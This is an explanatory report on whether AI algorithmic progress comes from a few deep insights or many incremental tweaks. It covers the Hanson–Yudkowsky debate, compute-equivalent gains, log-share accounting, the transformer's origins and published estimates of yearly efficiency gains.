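# Do AI algorithms improve through a few deep insights or many small changes?

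## What is the dispute, and how is an improvement in an algorithm measured?

An AI model's performance depends on the computation and data used to train it, and on its algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the training procedure. Better algorithms let a developer match an older model's performance with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in this sense between 2012, when neural networks began to take over the field, and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) start from that estimate and ask whether the gain came from a few large improvements or many small ones.

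In a 1998 mailing-list thread called *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI improves through a few deep insights or many small ones. Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights explained most of AI progress, they would fit on a single page, and whoever understood the page could program AI about as well as the experts. Yudkowsky answered that general relativity takes two sentences to state and years to understand. Ten years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture "mostly about deep insights". In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he guessed that the field needed about ten more such insights to build a machine that could rival the brain. Hanson expected useful tools to need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders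 and users, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate. Neither denied that the other's kind of insight exists. Hanson supposed that the sizes of insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large, so the two disagree about how much of the total progress comes from the few largest.

Forecasts of a sudden jump, in which AI capability rises within a short time by as much as it did over years of earlier progress, depend on innovation being lumpy, meaning that a few advances account for most of the total gain. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are. If one team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it, that AI might search for the next insight better than all the other teams together, find it, and pull further ahead. If insights are small, each one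 gives its finder only a slight lead, and rivals have time to copy it or find others.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training changes them little by little until the network's outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, it is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that the model trains on, an approximation Gundlach and colleagues also use. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that in a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text, only the parameters in the active part count. According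 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

During pretraining, the large first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour and reasoning. Most measurements of algorithmic progress concern pretraining, partly because, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out, developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

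Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers compute it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the text. A loss of 5.3 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 200 on geometric average, and a loss of 1.9 means about 1 in 7. Text is never fully predictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss. Gundlach and colleagues put this irreducible loss at 1.9 for their data, within the range of 1.68 to 2.01 that earlier studies found.

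This report refers often to two network designs, the LSTM and the transformer. The LSTM ("long short-term memory") was the leading design for language modelling before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, with learned gates that control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the work is hard to spread over many processors, and information from early in a passage can be lost over many updates. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, and it underlies today's language models. It replaces the running memory with attention. For each token, the network computes which other tokens in the passage are relevant and uses information from them directly. The transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips.

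A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. The usual form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E the irreducible loss and A a constant. The scaling exponent α sets how steeply loss falls. For a small modern transformer, Gundlach and colleagues fitted A = 86.2 and α = 0.093, with E held at 1.9. On those numbers, ten times more compute removes only about 19% of the reducible loss, the part above E, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times more compute. Buying lower loss with compute alone is very expensive, which is why a better algorithm is worth so much.

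### The compute-equivalent gain

The same flatness makes raw differences in loss a poor measure of algorithmic improvement. On the fit above, a developer using the old method would need about 11% more compute to lower the reducible loss by only 1%. Scores on different tests are also hard to compare, since ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting all such improvements into a single measure, the compute-equivalent gain.

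If method A needs compute C to reach some loss, and method B reaches the same loss with C/f, the gain of B over A is f. A gain of 5× means that the old method needs five times as much compute to reach the same loss. Davidson and colleagues take a model trained with compute C, add the improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match its performance. The gain is then C′/C. On Epoch AI's graph of capability against compute, a gain of f by either definition shifts the curve to the left by a factor of f.

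The two procedures give the same answer as long as the improvement is scale-invariant, meaning that the shift is the same everywhere along the curve. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements as scale-dependent, meaning that they help more in larger training runs. A gain from one of these means little unless it is reported with the amount of compute at which it was measured and the reference algorithm, which is the older method it was compared with.

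Researchers measure how much a single component contributes by running an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts that component. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They swapped one part at a time, retuned the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the parameters), and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text, was 1.44× more efficient than the encoding in the original transformer.

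Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to get the same result. It equals the compute a developer spends multiplied by the algorithmic gain. In an early use of this measure, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. The compute itself grew 300,000 times, which implies an algorithmic gain of 25×. The baseline was a 2012 model scaled up with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas.

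The same conversion can express the size of an insight in years of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, an insight that improved efficiency 10× all at once would equal between 1.3 and 3.3 years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

Effective compute depends on the measure of performance used, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses, because the analyst has to choose how to judge when the old and new methods perform equally well. For example, Davidson and colleagues studied InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They put the gain at more than 3,900× on instruction following and found no gain on many other language tests. Most of the figures on pretraining use loss, which is a steadier measure, but a lower loss does not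 translate simply into a particular skill.

### Comparing gains by log share

Gains multiply, so if one change halves the compute a developer needs and another cuts it to a third, the two together should cut it to a sixth. This complicates working out which improvement contributed most.

If one insight cuts the compute an algorithm needs by 10× and nine tweaks cut it by 1.3× each, the tweaks together cut it by 1.3^9, or about 10.6×, roughly as much as the insight. Suppose the old method needed 100 units of compute. If the insight comes first, it saves 90 units, and the tweaks save only about 9 of the remaining 10. If the tweaks come first, they save about 91 units, and the insight saves between 8 and 9. Measuring by units saved therefore gives most of the credit to whichever came first.

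Logarithms remove the problem, because they turn multiplication into addition. The log share of an improvement is the logarithm of its own gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain:

log share = log f / log F

where f is the gain from the one improvement and F the gain from all of them together. In a total gain of 100×, an insight worth 10× has a log share of exactly one half, whatever the order. In the example above, where the total is about 106×, the insight has 49% and each tweak between 5 and 6%. Smaller tweaks can add up in the same way if there are enough of them: it takes about 24 improvements of 1.1× to match one of 10×.

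An improvement's share of the total gain depends heavily on whether it is calculated from plain numbers or from logarithms. In their main result, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360× and attribute a 352× gain to the move from the LSTM to an early transformer. That move accounts for about a tenth of the total in plain numbers, but 72% in logarithms.

Log shares assume that the gains from different components multiply, which is only approximately true because a component's benefit can depend on the rest of the system. Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting the parameters during training, makes transformers more efficient, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used other rules. Log shares also don't show when the gains occurred. Nine tweaks spread over nine years can together have the same share of the total as one insight that arrives in a single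 month, but somebody forecasting a sudden jump would treat them very differently.

### What the measure leaves out

Some changes matter mainly because they prevent training runs from failing, and the compute-equivalent gain captures little of this benefit. In a failed run, the loss may shoot up or stop falling, and the developer loses the compute already used. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.67× for a version of Adam over SGD, a simpler and older rule, when they gave SGD favourable settings and small batches of text. With larger batches, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD. They also name changes that save time and energy but don't reduce the number of operations, and so show no gain on a measure that counts operations. One example is FlashAttention, a faster way to run the attention step on a chip.

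Measuring an improvement by the training compute it saves also leaves out the cost of running the model. Developers pay for training once but pay for running the model every time somebody uses it, and an improvement can lower one cost while raising the other. In one case from Davidson and colleagues, a second program rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the best. This improved results as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. The omission can also make an improvement look too small. People often value mixture of experts because it makes a model cheaper to run, but Gundlach and colleagues credit it with at most a 2× gain in training.

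Improvements are hardest to measure when they create abilities that no earlier model had. Estimates of this kind hold performance fixed by design, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes of the ones it uses, so they measure how much less compute is needed to do what some model could already do. If the older method levels off before it reaches the new performance, no amount of compute would let it catch up, and the gain has no finite value. A commenter on the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that post-training methods still count as efficiency improvements, because a much smaller model that has them can match a larger one that lacks them. This holds where such a larger model exists. But the same commenter credits reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check with making possible advanced mathematics and much of programming,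 which were far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4. For those abilities, a comparison with the older models can at best give a lower bound on the gain, and an insight behind them may be larger than its log share suggests.

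## What separates a deep insight from an incremental tweak?

A large log share doesn't by itself make an advance a deep insight, because "insight" suggests a new idea as well as a large effect, and an advance can have one without the other.

Scholars of science and business made similar distinctions long before the dispute over AI. Yin and Wang (2026) list six in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. The best known is Thomas Kuhn's, from 1962, between normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they take for granted, and a paradigm shift, which replaces the framework. Kuhn's distinction is too coarse for recent AI. Since 2012 the framework has been to train large neural networks on large amounts of data. The transformer didn't change that, so by Kuhn's standard it was arguably normal science.

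Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark drew a more useful distinction in 1990. A modular innovation changes one component but keeps the way the components fit together, such as putting a new kind of motor in a fan. An architectural innovation rearranges components that may already be familiar. Either kind can have a large or small effect, though, so this distinction alone can't identify deep insights.

### Five possible tests

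Size is the easiest test to apply. An analyst can rank advances by compute-equivalent gain or log share and call the largest ones deep. But any cutoff is arbitrary, and a large gain may come from dozens of unrelated fixes that a developer released together.

Another test is whether the advance changes the scaling exponent. An improvement that lowers only the constant A in the scaling law is scale-invariant. One that raises the exponent from α₁ to α₂, with the irreducible loss unchanged, gives a gain proportional to C^(α₂/α₁ − 1), where C is the compute that the new method uses. If the new exponent is 20% higher, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6. Such a change raises the return on all later compute, which is a good reason to call it deep. But measuring it requires training both methods at several scales, and a small error in the exponent produces a large error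 in the extrapolated gain.

Conceptual novelty is closest to the ordinary meaning of "insight", and to what Hanson had in mind when he imagined the big insights fitting on one page. Nobody has a good way to measure it, and almost every idea builds on an earlier one.

An advance may also matter mainly for the improvements it makes possible. Yin and Wang model innovation as a process in which each new record creates a "runway" of small refinements. Counting refinements is an unreliable way to measure an advance's importance, though, because popular designs get more of them. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. Some of the transformer's refinements may therefore reflect how many people worked on it.

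Finally, one can estimate how much longer the field would have taken to find the idea if its discoverers had worked on something else. This is most relevant to whether one team can get far ahead, since the first team to find an idea gets only a short lead if others are close to it. Near-simultaneous discoveries suggest the wait would have been short. A long wait is harder to interpret, because the idea may have been difficult, few people may have been looking for it, or computers may have been too small for it to help.

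### The tests applied to five advances

The table covers five advances, including residual connections and reasoning training. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to teach a language model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues calculated or cited the multipliers, and many of the other entries are judgements.

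| Advance | Size of gain | Higher scaling exponent? | New idea? | Later improvements | Wait without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352× over an LSTM at 2023 compute | Yes | New arrangement of mostly known parts | Very many | Perhaps short; rivals had the same aim |
| Residual connections | None in a shallower network, large in a deeper one | Not measured | Simpler form of known shortcuts | Very many, including the transformer | Short; a close relative appeared the same year |
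| Mixture of experts | About 2× | Unclear | Yes in the early 1990s, no by 2017 | Some | Unclear; the payoff took decades |
| Corrected data ratio (Chinchilla) | 3.7× at 2023 compute | No, but the gain grows with compute | No | Few | Unclear; the old rule lasted two years |
| Reasoning training | About 10×, with costlier answers | Unknown | New use of known methods | Many, still arriving | Unknown |

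Chinchilla is the most disputed case. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended putting most of any increase into size. In the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues summarize that rule as growing the model 5.5 times and the text 1.8 times when compute grows tenfold. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the older rule enlarges the model about 166 times and the newer one about 32 times. Because this gap widens with compute, the older rule did little harm in small training runs and more in large ones.

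To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. The original mistake came partly from the 2020 study using the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in all its runs, whatever their length, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Correcting the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data involved hardly any new concept, but the gain has a log share of about 16% in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

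Whether mixture of experts looks like a deep insight or an incremental tweak depends on when you judge it. The idea dates from the early 1990s, before most of today's AI researchers entered the field, and anyone judging it by novelty would have had to do so then. In 2017 a team that included Noam Shazeer used it to build a very large recurrent network for translation. Later that year, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and compared it with that network on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. From English to German, the mixture of experts scored 26.0, while the smaller of the paper's two transformers scored 27.3 with about a sixth of the training compute. Five years later, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the advantage of mixture of experts seemed to diminish in very large models, though they warned that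 the study behind this view might understate it. Developers have since adopted the design widely, so anyone who ranked it by its results in 2017 or 2022 would have placed it too low.

Residual connections show that a change with no visible benefit at one network size can be decisive at another. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that deeper networks often did worse than shallower ones. The extra layers could have avoided doing harm by passing their input on unchanged, but training failed to find even this simple solution. The researchers therefore had a block of layers compute a correction F(x) and output F(x) + x, so that the block only has to push its correction towards zero to pass its input on.

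On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the change barely affected an 18-layer network, lowering its error rate from 27.94% to 27.88%. In a 34-layer network, it lowered the error rate from 28.54% to 25.03%. Going from 18 to 34 layers doubled the computation per image but made the ordinary network slightly worse, so extra depth alone would not have produced this improvement.

### What was new in the transformer?

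The transformer passes more of the tests than any other advance in the table, but much of it came from earlier papers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Neural translation systems of the time typically used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another to turn that list into a translation, and they translated long sentences poorly. Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate list for every source word. Before producing each new word, their network scored the relevance of every source word, turned the scores into weights that summed to one, and used the weights to average the lists. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. The networks around the attention step were still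 recurrent.

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) went further on a narrower task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its model used attention without any information about word order, and it achieved the best results at the time with almost ten times fewer parameters than earlier work. Jakob Uszkoreit was one of the paper's four authors. According to the transformer paper's contribution note, he then proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the words of a passage attend to one another. Several other models already used self-attention.

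Vaswani and colleagues took residual connections from He and colleagues. They took layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton. Even the attention formula was mostly familiar:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word has a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers, which the network stacks into the tables Q, K and V. The network scores a word's query against every key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The new part was dividing the scores by √d before the softmax, where d is the length of each query and key. Scores tend to grow with d, and very large scores leave the network almost no signal to learn from.

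Shazeer proposed this scaling and two other additions: multi-head attention, which runs several narrower attention steps side by side with about the same total computation, and a set of sine and cosine waves that marks each word's position. When Vaswani and colleagues tested these two additions, using a single head lowered the BLEU score by 0.9, and replacing the waves with learned position markers made almost no difference. Removing dropout, an older technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the score by 1.2, more than either change.

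The Transformer's main novelty was leaving out recurrence and convolution (a method that combines neighbouring positions). "Attention Is All You Need" presented it as the first model of its kind, to the authors' knowledge, to rely entirely on self-attention. Dropping recurrence let the network process a whole training passage at once. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the Transformer was an architectural innovation, made mostly of existing components.

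Other researchers were also trying to reduce step-by-step computation. The paper names three convolutional designs with this aim, although in at least two of them distant words were harder to connect than nearby ones. Another team would plausibly have dropped recurrence within a few years, but there is no way to test this.

### How many insights is that?

One could count the transformer as a single insight from 2017 or as at least four advances: attention in 2014, residual connections in 2015, layer normalisation in 2016 and the removal of recurrence in 2017. The 352× gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured has a log share of 72% if it belongs to one advance, but if four advances contributed equally, each would be worth about 4.3× and have a log share of 18%.

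The finer count has a real basis in this case. Gundlach and colleagues compared an early transformer with a plain single-layer LSTM without attention, of a kind available in 2012. Their 352× therefore covers the whole difference between the two, including what attention, residual connections and normalisation contributed. They did not divide it further, and any division would be partly arbitrary because the components depend on one another. For example, residual connections had almost no value at 18 layers, so their share would depend on the depth of the network tested.

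Either side can count insights in a way that suits its view. Someone who favours many small insights can split the transformer until no piece looks large, and someone who favours a few deep ones can bundle all later refinements into a single "modern transformer". Counting the transformer as many insights also doesn't mean its gains arrived gradually. If the earlier components gave only part of their benefit inside recurrent networks, much of the gain became available when the last component was added. To forecast sudden jumps, it matters more when the gain became available than how many pieces produced it.

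### Hindsight and credit

In 2017 the transformer looked like an advance in translation. Vaswani and colleagues reported a lead of about two BLEU points in English-to-German translation, tried the design on one other task, grammatical parsing, and said they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. The transformer's largest measured gains appear only with more compute than anyone was then spending on language models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers can miss advances of this kind because they may look modest in small experiments. Important ideas also seem easier to recognise in hindsight than they were at the time, because people forget the equally promising ones that led nowhere.

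Disputes over credit also distort judgments about which ideas were deep insights. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) notes that the residual learning paper had become the most cited scientific article of the century by 2025, then traces the method's longer history. Schmidhuber has a stake in the answer because he co-authored highway networks, which also carried information around layers but used learned gates to control how much passed through. Kaiming He and colleagues, who wrote the residual learning paper, acknowledged highway networks as concurrent work and cited older shortcuts too. They argued that their own version was simpler, always left the path open, and worked at depths where highway networks had not shown gains. It is hard to tell from the two designs whether removing the gate was a deep insight or a useful simplification.

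Attention is just as hard to date. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) describes a 2016 proof that attention without its normalising step is equivalent to the "fast weight programmers" that Schmidhuber developed in the early 1990s. By 2016, Bahdanau and colleagues had already introduced attention to solve a practical problem with translating long sentences. If we date the insight by the earliest equivalent mathematics, it came about twenty years before it affected translation.

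A paper famous for one idea can also depend on many small changes to make that idea work. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, credits Niki Parmar in its contribution note with designing and testing "countless model variants", and two other authors with replacing the team's earlier code, "greatly improving results".

### A working definition

From here on, a deep insight means a conceptual change that has a large effect and makes further improvements possible. An incremental tweak is a small change within an existing design that gives a modest gain. A new arrangement of known parts can count as a conceptual change, so the transformer and residual connections both qualify. Reasoning training probably qualifies too, though the evidence is thinner. Mixture of experts doesn't qualify because its training gain is too small, at least using Gundlach and colleagues' figure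 of 2×.

Chinchilla fits neither category. Its 3.7× gain is substantial, equal to between nine months and two years of ordinary progress if algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year, but the idea was a corrected ratio of model size to training data. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, counting Chinchilla as a deep insight raises the deep insights' share of the total gain, measured in logarithms, from 72% to 88%.

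"Large" has no natural threshold, and it can take years to learn whether an advance opens the way to others, so the definition works better for older advances than for recent ones. It also leaves open how finely to divide an advance. One reasonable convention is to count each change that a developer could adopt and test on its own, which would make attention, residual connections and the removal of recurrence three advances. The main measurement of the transformer's gain combines all three, so its figure of 352× is best read as an upper limit on what the 2017 paper itself added.

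## How fast have AI algorithms improved, and can the trend show where the gains came from?

Calculating each improvement's log share requires the total gain. Researchers have estimated this gain mostly by comparing models that developers trained over many years for their own purposes. One method tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a fixed score. The other fits a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date.

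### The cheapest model at a fixed score

An analyst can measure the rate of improvement by estimating how much compute each model used to reach a fixed score, then discarding every model that needed more than an earlier one. If compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, the remaining models fall roughly along a line, and its slope is the rate of improvement.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. For 79.1% of ImageNet photographs, the right label was among its five best guesses. They retrained most of the later designs from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the cheapest needed 44 times less compute, which means the requirement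 halved about every 16 months. Five designs held the record in turn:

| Record-holder | Year | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× | 39% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11× | 2.6× | 25% |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21× | 1.9× | 17% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× | 1.2× | 5% |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44× | 1.8× | 15% |

No step accounts for more than two-fifths of the total, which seems to favour several moderate improvements over one big one, although each record-holder combines many changes. The step from GoogLeNet to MobileNet, for example, includes batch normalisation, an earlier relative of layer normalisation. Its inventors had found that it cut the compute needed to match GoogLeNet's accuracy by 14×. The whole step from GoogLeNet to MobileNet cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's lower accuracy by only 2.6×,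 so the apparent size of an advance depends on the accuracy level chosen for the comparison. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it didn't learn at all.

The size of each step also depends on how the analyst trains the models. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden drops often raised the measured efficiency of the later designs by 2× to 4×, about as much as most of the steps in the table. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the data, but its developers trained it for 90. If they had stopped at 62, the total gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Other tasks improved at different rates. In translation, the transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute.

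### A formula fitted to hundreds of models

Using only the record-holders leaves very few points for fitting a trend. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Epoch AI, 2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image-recognition networks. They found that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

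Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this method to text. They started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper, which splits the reducible loss into one part that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows. They then let both model size and data become more effective each year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

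Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the number of years since a reference date. E is the irreducible loss, while A, B, α and β describe how loss responds to size and data. The rates a and b measure how quickly algorithms get better at using parameters and data, respectively. If two models have the same N and D but the newer one has a lower loss, the date is the only variable in the formula that can account for the difference. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

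The researchers gathered results for more than 400 language models on passages from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 of the models had all the information the formula needs. To stop a few large papers from dominating, they used at most three models from each paper. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the omitted model's loss.

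Their preferred model gave a halving every 8.4 months, or about 2.7× progress a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* gives a wider interval of 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence.

The well-known 22,000× figure comes from extending the trend across 2014 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues call a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×, and they could hardly have found one because nobody in 2014 was training language models with enough compute to compare with those of 2023. Small errors in the rate also compound. Over the same ten years, a halving every 14.3 months gives a gain of about 340×, and a halving every 4.5 months gives about 100 million×.

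Training compute grew roughly a million-fold over the decade. If the 22,000× figure for algorithmic gains is right, effective compute grew 22 billion-fold, and better algorithms account for a little over 40% of that growth on a log scale.

### Estimates since late 2025

The 2024 data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. More recent estimates mostly use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. But models tend to score near the top of a benchmark within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period.

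Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their method resembles the grading of students who sat different exams. It gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best predict the scores. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

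where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. It came to 0.168 on average, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point of the estimate is k, which is based on twelve models from three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Using the LLaMA 2 family gives progress of 4× a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. If added compute improves capability less, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement.

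Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, returned to the fixed-score method to measure catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match a score falls once some model has reached it. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks and calculated a rate at each of a dozen score levels. The median was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57×.

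The individual rates ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, and each was based on two to eight models. The highest came from a level that Grok 3 reached first, using enormous compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. A commenter suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and another inefficient model, Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew that claim but still thought the wide spread in rates showed that the method was unreliable.

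Catch-up can also be much faster than progress at the frontier, because a later developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A high rate is much better evidence of how quickly an ability spreads than of how quickly new abilities arrive.

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess for the rate of progress across all of training, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He described the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from one day to the next. The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates.

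| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition, fixed score | 1.7× | Not given |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | From 2012 | Image recognition, fitted formula | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Language pretraining, fitted formula | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | To 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
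| Scher, overall view | 2023–2025 | Catch-up on benchmarks | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | Recent years | All of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The rise down the table doesn't show that progress has accelerated, because the later estimates include post-training and catch-up, and the earlier ones don't.

Newer work has not narrowed the range. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) still calibrated their model in September with the 2024 study's estimate of 3× a year. They note that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024. They also credit better algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the time needed to train a model to the same loss as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That is about 2.5× a year, for a modest and fixed target.

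In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. If the compute needed to reach a given score had fallen tenfold a year on every task, most of these limits should have risen. A high average rate of improvement may therefore reflect very fast progress in a few areas.

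Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of roughly 3× to 4× a year. They are the 2024 estimate for pretraining, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of running open models. Price per answer and training loss are different quantities, so the similarity of their rates is little evidence that either estimate is right.

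### Do better-funded developers bias the estimates?

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers differ, and that they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

The developers with the most data may also have the best algorithms, which seems likely if both depend on money and skilled staff. The fit then attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer with excellent algorithms may instead be able to lead the field with a modest amount of data, while a rival with weaker algorithms compensates by using more. In that case, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

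Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and data sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. When better algorithms were paired with more data, at a correlation of 0.5, the method estimated 16.5% a year. When they were paired with less data, at a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated developers differ.

There is some evidence that the real bias is upward. In controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same, the exponent β that relates loss to data is about 0.37, but in the 2024 fit it was about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, a value nine times too low would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate for this would reduce it from 2.7× a year to about 1.12×. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal"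 of his own paper.

But a correction that large is hard to believe. Whitfill offers it only as a first pass, and the two exponents may differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models in each dataset. It also fits poorly with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU. Ho calculates that this implies progress of 2× to 5× a year, some of which may come from better data. At 1.12× a year, five years of progress would have totaled less than 2×.

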